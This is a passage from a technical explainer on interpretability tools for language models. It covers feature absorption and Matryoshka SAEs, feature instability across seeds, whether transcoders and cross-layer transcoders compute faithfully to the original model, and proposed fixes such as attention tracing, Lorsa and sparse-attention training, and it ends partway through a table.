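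Suppose "starts with S" lies along (1, 0) and "short" along (0, 1). Most tokens that start with S then have the activation (1, 0), and the token "short" has (1, 1). An SAE with two features can represent these tokens with a separate feature for each concept. It can also keep the "starts with S" feature but switch it off on "short", and represent that token with a merged feature that points along (1, 1). The merged feature's decoder vector has length 1, so the feature needs an activation of 1.41 to reconstruct (1, 1).

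| Token | Separate features: number active | Separate features: L1 penalty | Merged feature: number active | Merged feature: L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another word starting with S | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "short" | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both solutions reproduce every activation exactly. The merged one has the lower penalty no matter how rare "short" is. If 20 out of 1,000 tokens that start with S are "short", the features fire 1,020 times in total when separate and 1,000 times when merged. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but merging lets it use another active feature to reconstruct something else.

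An ordinary encoder can do this. If the general feature's encoder vector is (1, −1), its activation is 1 on (1, 0) and 0 on (1, 1). If the merged feature's encoder vector is (0, 1.41), its activation is 0 on (1, 0) and 1.41 on (1, 1). Absorption needs no spare feature, unlike giving a combination of two independent concepts its own feature, because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". The calculation also applies to transcoders if the two directions represent what the MLP adds to the residual stream for each concept.

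Chanin and colleagues found this case in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One feature fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's decoder vector was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's was. But the "short" feature activated about five times as strongly, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S".

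They then asked the model for the word's first letter. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's score for "S". After they took the "starts with S" direction out of the feature, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from a feature that anyone would have labelled "short". In an attribution graph, this word would seem to follow a different path from other words that start with S, even if the underlying model treats them all alike.

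To measure absorption more widely, Chanin and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a token's first letter from the model's activations. They looked for tokens that a probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's own features fired. They counted such a token as a case of absorption if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

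Bussmann and colleagues applied this method to SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 40 active features, a BatchTopK SAE had an absorption rate of 0.49, measured as a share of the tokens that the probes got right. The true rate may be higher, because the method misses cases where several features share the absorbed concept or where the main feature fires weakly. But this task is especially prone to absorption, since every word has a first letter and many words have their own feature, so the rate may not hold for other concepts.

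There is less evidence on transcoders. Paulo and colleagues found that transcoders and SAEs had similar amounts of absorption, but their measurements were noisy. Shabalin and Piotrowski write that neither splitting nor absorption appears in their transcoders by default. For CLTs, Ameisen and colleagues describe how absorption could produce a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles", but don't say how often this happens.

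### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues' remedy is the *Matryoshka SAE*, named after Russian nesting dolls because each of its dictionaries contains all the smaller ones. Their main experiment used five dictionaries, the smallest made up of the first 2,048 features and the largest of all 65,536. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and the training loss adds up their errors.

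In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "starts with S" feature. If that feature is off on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs (1, 1) as (0, 0), for a squared error of 2. If it fires with an activation of 1, the error is 1. Switching the general feature off now increases the small dictionary's error, and a later feature can represent the part specific to "short".

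With an average of 40 active features, the results were:

| | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE removed about 90% of the absorption and most of the splitting on this task, but its reconstruction was slightly worse and training took about 50% longer. Its features scored about as well on automated interpretability as those of the BatchTopK SAE. Since the two SAEs differ so much in absorption, that score evidently did not reflect the holes that absorption leaves in features.

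A small model trained on children's stories shows the same effect. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a general one that also fired on "Lily".

This scheme can keep specific features from firing. *HiPACE* (2026) argues that once the general feature is in place, a specific feature fires only if it reduces the squared error by more than the penalty for one extra active feature. If the part specific to "short" had a length of 0.3, the reduction would be 0.09, so with a penalty of 0.1 the feature would stay off. The argument depends on the smallest dictionary learning the general concept cleanly, which training doesn't guarantee.

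An SAE with fewer holes can still miss concepts. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known concepts, some far rarer than others. Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs each recovered only 7 to 9% of them, mostly the most common ones, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered the most, at 43%. Rare concepts may therefore have no matching feature in any of these dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues mention Matryoshka training as a possible remedy for their CLTs, but these results are all for SAEs.

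### Concepts that vary continuously

Some concepts are a matter of degree. To break a line in the right place, for instance, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains. Gurnee and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that each fire most strongly at a particular position in the line. Together, these features cover the whole range of positions.

No single one of these features matches the concept "position in the line". A label such as "about 40 characters in" may be accurate, but the number 40 could be an accident of training. Suppose the model represented position as a point on a circle, and a dictionary covered the circle with eight features, 45 degrees apart. Rotating all eight by 10 degrees would give another dictionary with different labels. If the positions are spread evenly around the circle, both dictionaries would have the same reconstruction error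 and sparsity penalty.

Comparing features with the underlying model's neurons can sometimes show where the divisions between features come from. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at eight clear line-position features in a transcoder for layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B. Seven of them rose and fell with position in almost the same way as a single neuron, so at least in this layer, the division of position into separate features mostly comes from the model's own neurons. The origin of some addition features is less certain. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that some of the less important ones, which fire at roughly regular intervals along the number line, are artefacts of how the model represents numbers.

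### Different seeds, different features

If features correspond to something definite in the model, two training runs on the same data should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same features from one run to the next either, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

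Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with TopK transcoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as shared if the other run had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the corresponding vector of the first.

| Features in the transcoder | Shared with the other run | Share of the dictionary | Share of all activations |
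|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of shared features. Of these features, 78% in the smallest transcoder and 48% in the largest closely match a single MLP neuron. Even the largest transcoder found only about as many shared features as the layer has neurons, which is 20,480 counting positive and negative activations separately.

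Part of the disagreement comes from the random starting point. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoder vectors that didn't match a neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their initial values, so training had left much of their random direction in place. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most live features had turned much further from their initial directions.

A feature that appears in only one run can still have an accurate label. For example, it may fire reliably on a particular phrase. But its absence from runs with other seeds raises doubt about whether the model itself uses the feature as a unit. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the stable features of SAEs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for predicting the next token. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly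 responded to rare surface details of the text.

They also made artificial data in which a concept varied along several directions at once. SAEs trained with different seeds found the same small space of directions but divided it into features differently. For concepts like this, a group of features can reflect something real in the model even though none of the individual features would reappear in another training run.

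## Whether the replacement computes the way the original does

Even if every feature matched one concept, a replacement model could reach the right output by different steps from the original model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list in different ways. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is the degree to which the replacement reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original model.

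A transcoder stands in for a computation, so it can have clear features and low error and still misrepresent how the model works. The transcoder and the model may then behave differently on unfamiliar text. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the underlying model's. This is less of a problem for SAEs, which only describe what an activation vector contains.

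Training puts some limit on how much a replacement model's computation can differ from the original's. A per-layer transcoder has to match the output of every MLP, one nonlinear step at a time. Olah notes that two sorting algorithms with the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same algorithm. The limit is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). It also has to match every MLP output, but its features in layer 1 can supply the output of layer 10, whatever the layers in between contributed.

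A replacement model can match the original's outputs without computing them the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) criticises interpretability researchers for calling a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) faithful when its outputs match, since an explanation drawn from a CLT is first an explanation of the replacement model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) relies on matching outputs. Its researchers didn't find a certain kind of circuit in a model with 0.6 billion weights, and they ruled out poor transcoders as the reason because the replacement model's top token matched the original's in 98.7% of cases. But transcoders could produce the same tokens through different steps, which would hide the circuit.

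### Changing both models and comparing the results

The criticism doesn't fully apply to Ameisen and colleagues, who define mechanistic faithfulness by how the original and replacement models respond to changes. In one test, they switched off each feature from the attribution graphs for 20 prompts in the original model and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. They compared these effects with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank everything in the same order, was 0.72. A feature's influence on the output also predicted how much switching it off changed the model's next-token probabilities better than direct edges or activations did.

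Some of this agreement is almost guaranteed. With attention held fixed, removing feature A lowers the input of any feature B that takes input from it by nearly the weight of the edge between them. Ameisen and colleagues say the real test is whether the change in B then affects a third feature and the output as the graph predicts. The correlation of 0.72 covers direct and indirect effects together, so it may overstate how well the graphs predict the indirect ones.

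In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues changed the residual stream at one token in both the local replacement model and the underlying model, using the same fixed attention patterns, and measured the resulting change in each later layer. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

For example, suppose the change shifts the next layer by (1, 0) in the underlying model and by (0.8, 0.6) in the replacement. The cosine similarity is 0.8 and the squared error is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4, matching both measurements. The two shifts are equally large but point about 37 degrees apart.

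The discrepancies grew over later layers. The direction of the response became gradually less accurate, while its size could become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation factors cause the errors in size. If a change doubles the length of the residual stream vector, normalisation in the underlying model divides by twice as much. The local replacement model still divides by the old number, so its next layer receives a vector twice as long as it should be.

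Larger CLTs had lower reconstruction errors but were slightly less faithful in this test, so lower reconstruction error does not imply greater faithfulness. Per-layer transcoders and CLTs had similar cosine similarities. The transcoders had lower squared error than the CLTs one layer after the change, but in the largest transcoders the error then built up slightly faster.

These results look worse than those of the case studies, where changing features usually had the expected effect, but the case studies used a more lenient test. Ameisen and colleagues typically changed whole groups of features, tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect. They also often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activations instead of switching them off. In the acronym example, switching off the feature that promotes the "A" of "DAG" had only a minor effect on the output,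 and they had to reduce the feature by five times its normal activation to see a clear effect. They describe this kind of validation as very coarse.

Another way to check a mechanism found with a CLT is to study the same behaviour without one. Arora and colleagues repeated one of Anthropic's case studies using MLP neurons and got analogous results. This makes it less likely that the mechanism was an artifact of the CLT, but they used a different model, so they couldn't confirm the individual steps.

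### A transcoder that memorises

To show how a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism, Olah used a network that replaces every entry of its input with its absolute value. Two ReLU neurons per entry are enough:

$$|x_i|=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

For an entry of −0.6, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.6. Olah trained a transcoder with a tanh penalty on random, mostly zero inputs, and it learned almost exactly these units.

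He then made 5% of the training inputs identical. The repeated input $p$ had a 1 in its first three entries and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that fires on $p$ and writes $p$:

$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

The ordinary features for the first three entries also stopped firing on $p$. The underlying network processes $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network had not.

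The sparsity penalty explains why. The ordinary solution needs three active features on $p$, while the special feature can replace all three, so with a saturated tanh the penalty is about 1 instead of 3. Olah found that these features need both repeated data and sparsity pressure to form, and that the product of the two determines whether they do.

The output on $p$ is correct either way, but a small change to the input reveals the difference. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, so the special feature has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 on $p$. If the first entry rises to 1.1, the first three outputs of the underlying network are (1.1, 1, 1). The special feature's activation also rises to 1.1, so the transcoder's outputs are (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). Each of these outputs depends on all three inputs in the transcoder but on only one in the network.

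Real training text also contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, and language models memorise some of them. A transcoder feature that fires only on one of these passages would be faithful if the language model had memorised it, but the feature's examples and label would look the same if only the transcoder had. Olah describes the note as very preliminary, and the toy model shows that the problem can occur but doesn't show how often it does.

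### Two steps turned into a lookup table

Olah's transcoder replaced a single layer. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, studied what a CLT does when the underlying model needs two layers. They set the weights of a small network by hand to compute

$$(a\ \text{XOR}\ b)\ \text{AND}\ (c\ \text{XOR}\ d)$$

where each input is 1 (true) or −1 (false), and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

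$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one:

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a$ and $c$ are 1 and $b$ and $d$ are −1, then $e$ and $g$ are both 1, and $i$ is 2 − 1 = 1. If $c$ changes to −1, $g$ falls to 0 and so does $i$. The second layer computes its output from the first layer's results, so the network uses two steps.

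Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT turned the calculation into a lookup table, which reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four features each responded to one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and set the matching intermediate results to zero.

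This is possible because a single unit can recognise one of the four true cases directly. For example,

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1), where the four terms add up to 4. Flipping any input lowers that sum by at least 2, so the unit gives 0 for the other 15 inputs.

An attribution graph from this CLT would show the inputs leading directly to the answer. But in the original network, the answer disappears if the second layer can no longer read the intermediate results $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. Lange and colleagues also trained per-layer transcoders for comparison, and these preserved the intermediate step. Their second-layer features read only from the four intermediate results and fired only when the expression was true.

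The lookup table is sparser than the original network only when the expression is true. In that case, one CLT feature is active, compared with three neurons. When the expression is false, two or three features are active, compared with at most one neuron. But the counts aren't quite comparable, because Lange and colleagues standardised the activations before training, so a neuron's output of zero became a nonzero number that the CLT had to reproduce.

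### Why shortcuts cost so little

Lange and colleagues argue that the training loss encourages such shortcuts because it rises very little when an active feature writes to additional layers. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and writes to three layers, with a decoder vector of length 1 for each. The sparsity penalty uses the length of the three vectors joined into one, which is $\sqrt{1+1+1}\approx1.73$. Three separate features, each writing to one layer, would have lengths that add up to 3. Writing to the second and third layers therefore adds 0.73 to the total length with a single feature and 2 with additional features.

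The gap widens with more layers. For ten layers, the joined length is 3.16, compared with 10 for separate features. Once the tanh saturates, writing to more layers adds almost nothing to the penalty, as the figures for Anthropic's value of $c=4$ show.

| Penalty | One feature writing to one layer | One feature writing to three layers | Three features writing to one layer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined length times activation | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |
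| Tanh with $c=4$ | 0.999 | 1.000 | 2.998 |
| Number of active features | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last row also applies to TopK, where a feature counts once toward the limit on active features no matter how many layers it writes to.

The same reduction in the penalty merged the chain of Copenhagen features into one. The reduction is just as large if the later layers compute something new from the earlier result, so the penalty doesn't distinguish a repeated concept from a real intermediate step.

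A shortcut can need many more features and still have a low sparsity penalty, because the penalty depends only on the features that are active. If the toy expression had ten XORs instead of two, it would be true for $2^{10}=1{,}024$ inputs, and a lookup table would need a feature for each. Only one of those features would be active at a time. The two-step version would need only 20 neurons in the first layer and one in the second. Dictionary size does limit lookup tables, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be feasible for the much richer inputs of a language model.

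Attention also limits the shortcuts a CLT can take. If a head in layer 10 brings in information from an earlier token, features in layers 1 to 9 at the current token can't have used it. A CLT can therefore skip steps between such transfers more easily than it can skip the transfers themselves. The toy network has no attention, so it lacks this restriction.

### Signs of shortcuts in GPT-2 and Gemma

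If CLTs move computation into early features, more features should be active in early layers than in later ones. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders. Both had about 10,000 features per layer, with 12 to 15 active on average. To make the comparison fair, they trained the transcoders for all layers together, with one summed loss.

In the CLT, the first layer's L0 was often more than three times that of later layers, while in the per-layer transcoders L0 was similar across layers. The uneven pattern must therefore come from cross-layer writing, not from the activations themselves.

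A CLT could have a high L0 in its early layers without skipping real steps. If a concept persists from the first layer to the last, the CLT should represent it once, in the first layer, which would raise the early L0. Lange and colleagues agree that a persistent feature can look identical to a shortcut. The pattern may also depend on the model or the training method, since ByteDance's Cross-Layer TopK CLT used more features than average in most of the middle layers.

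On Gemma 2 2B, Lange and colleagues built attribution graphs for dozens of prompts, including memorised passages, prompts they wrote themselves and sentences from the internet. They used a CLT trained by Hanna and Piotrowski, and per-layer transcoders from Google DeepMind. For each graph, they added up the positive edges to the most likely output token. With the CLT, nearly all of this contribution came from features in the first two layers. With the per-layer transcoders, it was spread fairly evenly over all layers. Different groups trained the CLT and the transcoders, so other differences between the networks could explain part of this result.

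The most detailed example is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer transcoders, two groups of late features were important for this prediction. One promoted all forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other fired on lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more of them, so together the two groups favoured "sell".

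The verb-list features weren't specific to the licence. They fired at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with verb lists and in none of 20 control prompts. Setting them to a moderately negative value made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". The same change had a similar effect on a licence that Lange and colleagues invented, so the features affect the model's behaviour outside memorised text.

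They found no counterpart in the CLT. Its graph contained a feature that promotes "sell" and another that fires on the commas in this particular list, but both got most of their input from features in the first two layers. Many of those features responded to a single token or fired on almost any text. The CLT's graph implies that the model had memorised the passage, whereas the per-layer transcoders imply that it used general knowledge of grammar, with a small correction for the licence.

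The steering results favour the second account, since the CLT has no feature that would explain them. They show that the model responds when someone changes these features, but not that it relies on them when it completes the licence without intervention. Lange and colleagues say that the CLT could be right in this case and that the intermediate step could be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

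### Does a different route matter if the answer is right?

When Lange and colleagues published an early version of their work online, one reader argued that faithfulness matters only if it affects predictions about new inputs. He suggested testing the toy models on inputs other than 1 and −1. A lookup table made of the four simple units described earlier would fail this test. For the input (2, −1, 1, 1), the original network computes $e=2$ and sets the other three neurons to 0, so its answer is 1. None of the four lookup units fires, so the table gives 0.

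Lange and colleagues liked the suggestion but thought faithfulness requires more. Two models could both multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their answers would always match, but a correct account of how one multiplies would be false of the other. The reader replied that he only cared about cases where the wrong account leads to wrong predictions.

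Whether a replacement must compute the way the original does depends on what the explanation is for. Matching the original's outputs is enough for predicting them. But someone who wants to know whether the model works through a problem or recalls a memorised answer needs a replacement that follows the same steps, even if both methods give the right answer on every test.

Another reader argued that a CLT with features only in the first layer could be faithful, since one MLP layer can compute the whole expression. Lange and colleagues replied that the network they built does it in two steps, and a CLT is supposed to reveal those steps. The same reader thought the licence example might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. Lange and colleagues answered that the loss encourages CLTs to miss features of this kind, but agreed that they needed more case studies. The toy model shows that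 CLTs can skip steps, but without those studies the evidence from language models remains suggestive.

### Three accounts of one circuit

Nobody knows the true steps behind most behaviours of language models. A partial exception is how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studied this behaviour without sparse features, so its account provides an independent check on replacement models. On average, GPT-2 small gave valid end years 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones.

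They used *path patching*, which changes what one part of the model sends to another while leaving its other connections alone. They ran the model on the original prompt, but replaced the activations along one path with those from the same prompt with the start year ending in "01". If the model then gave more probability to years that were too early, that path mattered.

A few attention heads carried the start year to the final token, and the last four MLP layers did the comparison. The first of those four worked mainly through the other three. Patching its direct effect on the output lowered performance by 14%, while patching its effect through the later MLPs lowered it by 39%. For the second-to-last MLP, the direct effect was larger, at 56% compared with 16%. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the MLPs compute the result together in steps.

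When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received "01", GPT-2 kept 89.5% of its performance. Swapping these inputs made GPT-2 favour invalid years. No single neuron in the second-to-last MLP made the comparison, because a neuron's activation only scales a fixed pattern of effects on the output, and the correct pattern depends on the start year. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of the correct pattern.

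In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues traced the same behaviour with transcoders. In their graph for one prompt, much of the attribution went to features in the second-to-last MLP, which received the start year through an attention head that is also in the 2023 circuit. They then looked at 100 prompts with different start years and found that the most important features fired on start years in a certain range and promoted the years after it.

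Dunefsky and colleagues also measured how well the model did when they kept only the most important features or neurons in this MLP. The model did better with up to 23 features than with the same number of neurons, but adding the 24th feature, which promoted all years about equally, caused a sharp drop in performance. The full transcoder didn't recover all of the original performance. Their account fits the 2023 circuit well, but they knew from that work which MLP to examine and replaced only that one in their measurements.

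Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied a CLT with about 590,000 features to the prompt with the start year 1711. The researchers picked the features with the strongest direct effects on the ten most likely outputs, and then tested them on about 100 start years. The result was less tidy than the 2023 circuit:

- The most important feature for the output "18" promoted late years, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year. It could promote 62 even when the war began in 90.
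- One feature fired only for start years near 11, and another affected the output only when the start year was exactly 11.
- A fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, which works against the task for many start years.

| | 2023 circuit | 2024 transcoder | Goodfire's CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Path patching of heads, MLPs and neurons | Features in one MLP | Features in all layers |
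| Prompts used to choose the parts | Many start years | One prompt, then 100 start years | One start year |
| How the model compares years | In steps, across the last four MLPs and many neurons | A few features, each for a range of start years | Broad features for late years and narrow ones for particular start years |

At least some of the narrow features, which resemble the lookup table in the XOR model, have a simpler explanation. Goodfire chose the features using only the start year 1711, so features for start years near 11 were more likely to be selected, and other start years may have similar features. The researchers suggest that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. They also measured each feature in isolation. On ordinary text, the broad feature for late years fired most strongly just before a year later than those already mentioned, so its activation may depend on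 context in a way that this measurement missed.

The original model might use a lookup table too. Hanna and colleagues couldn't rule out that the MLPs retrieve memorised lists of years greater than the start year. GPT-2 also used the same circuit when it shouldn't have, predicting a later year after "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17". A CLT with lookup-like features could therefore be faithful to a model like this.

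The features that Goodfire found most important were often in later layers, so this CLT hadn't moved the whole comparison to the beginning of the model. But Goodfire measured only direct effects on the output, which can't show whether the CLT preserves the steps between the last four MLPs. The 2023 results suggest a way to test this, because they imply that in a faithful CLT, features that reproduce the first of those four MLPs should affect the answer mainly through features in the later three.

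## Proposed repairs and alternatives

CLTs and transcoders imitate only the MLPs, so several proposals try to explain attention as well. Others try to stop CLTs from skipping steps. Instead of training a replacement, some researchers trace the original model's neurons, and others train a language model that is easier to trace.

### Why a head attends to a token

Attribution graphs treat attention weights as constants, so they couldn't show how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted "Sally" after "Aunt" in a prompt that had already mentioned "Aunt Sally". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by dividing each attention score among pairs of features.

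A head computes a score for every earlier token and then converts the scores into attention weights. Each score depends on two residual stream vectors, $r_q$ at the current token (the query) and $r_k$ at the earlier one (the key):

$$s=r_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,r_k$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ is fixed for each head. If SAEs describe both vectors as sums of features, multiplying out the product gives one term per pair:

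$$s=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,a_j\,\big(f_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,f_j\big)+\text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Feature $i$ is active on the current token and feature $j$ on the earlier one. Here $a$ stands for their activations and $f$ for their decoder vectors. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the term in brackets is 0.5, this pair adds 3 to the score.

Researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge in the graph. This is hard with transcoders, because an edge can span many layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, an effect that crosses five layers can pass through one head or bypass them all at each layer, which gives 13⁵ = 371,293 possible routes. Kamath and colleagues therefore used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But this makes effects through the MLPs nonlinear again, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve. Kamath and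 colleagues also tried methods that kept the transcoders, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues found two steps. Some heads first copied "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token, because features for first names matched features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku predicted typical names for aunts instead.

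The method also supplied part of the missing explanation for how Haiku answered the question about the end of World War II. The heads that carried the answer attended more to tokens with "correct answer" features, which were active around "1945" in the text. But error nodes hid much of how Haiku identified 1945 as correct.

The clearest gain came from asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow and, separately, whether it is red. In both cases, features on "banana" led to the answer, but they didn't explain why it was "Yes" for yellow and "No" for red. One set of attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched and another set when it didn't, which accounted for the difference. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the features these heads read was enough to turn "Yes" into "No".

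A token's attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores, because the weights have to add up to 1. If "Sally" has a score of 4 and the only other candidate has 2, "Sally" gets 88% of the attention. If the other score rises to 4, "Sally" gets only 50%. Kamath and colleagues still have to search for such competition by hand.

### Splitting heads into smaller units

A single attention head can also perform several unrelated functions, and several heads can share one function. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call this *attention superposition*. They propose Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which is the equivalent of a transcoder for an attention layer instead of an MLP. It receives the layer's input and is trained to predict the layer's output with thousands of small heads, few of which are active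 on each token.

Each Lorsa head reads one direction, $w_v$, and writes one direction, $w_o$. Its activation on token $i$ is

$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,(w_v\cdot x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream vector at token $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to it. The head then adds $z_i\,w_o$ to the output. If it gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and reads 4 from one and 0 from the other, its activation is 2.8, all of it from the token with the weight of 0.7. Lorsa keeps only the heads with the largest activations.

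| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Original attention weights per layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Lorsa weights per layer | 18 million | 512 million |

About a quarter of the Lorsa heads did work that the original model spreads over several heads. One of them predicts "you" when an earlier passage suggests it, a task that two heads in Pythia-160M share almost equally. For the sum 36 + 62 in Llama 3.1 8B, three Lorsa heads carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits from 4 to 6, and one to last digits from 6 to 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

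On automated interpretability tests, Lorsa heads scored better than SAE features in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. But most Lorsa heads were inactive, which wastes much of the computation. The heads also aren't fully independent, because groups of 64 or 128 share the matrices that determine where they attend in order to save weights. A head's attention pattern may therefore be partly shaped by the other heads in its group.

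He and colleagues belong to OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University. The team introduced *complete replacement models*, which combine Lorsa with transcoders, in February 2026, according to the page for its software library, *Llamascopium*. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public version for Qwen3-1.7B. In its graphs, each Lorsa head is a node, and selecting one shows the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention. "Complete" means that the replacement covers both attention and MLPs, but Lorsa still has reconstruction errors, which He and colleagues found to resemble those of SAEs trained on the same layer.

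### Training attention to be sparse

In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) changed the underlying model instead of imitating its attention. In an ordinary transformer, no attention weight is exactly zero, so every token draws at least slightly on every earlier one. Draye and colleagues added a gate to each of these links. A closed gate blocks the link completely, and the model learns when to open each gate.

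Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the next-token loss below a limit. It puts more weight on closing gates when the loss is under the limit, and more on prediction when the loss goes over.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Links still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The GPT-2 runs used passages of 64 tokens, which allow 2,080 links per head, counting each token's link to itself. An average head would therefore keep only four or five of them. Prediction gets slightly worse. OLMo's increase in loss means it typically gives the correct next token about 5% less probability than before.

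Draye and colleagues needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections than in the original model to reproduce 90% of its preference for a right answer over a wrong one. They also report that attribution graphs made with CLTs became easier to read, because fewer heads contributed to each edge.

However, an explanation of the sparse model may not be true of the original. Draye and colleagues give the example of two small networks that both add two-digit numbers correctly. The ordinary network spreads information across all the tokens, while the one trained with the penalty uses a few clear links, so the penalty evidently changed the method. This is fine if people then use the sparse model, but it makes the sparse model a doubtful guide to the original.

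### Charging a feature for every layer it writes to

A separate problem with CLTs is that they can turn several steps into one, because the sparsity penalty increases so little when a feature writes to more layers. Lange and colleagues suggested a penalty that adds up the lengths of a feature's separate decoder vectors, instead of taking the length of the vectors joined together. Writing to three layers would then count as much as three separate features.

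One practitioner tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how L0 was distributed over the layers. The decoder vectors also varied more in length, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh.

The tanh itself may explain why so little changed. The penalties below are calculated with Anthropic's constant of 4, an activation of 1 and decoder vectors of length 1.

| Penalty | One layer | Three layers |
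|---|---|---|
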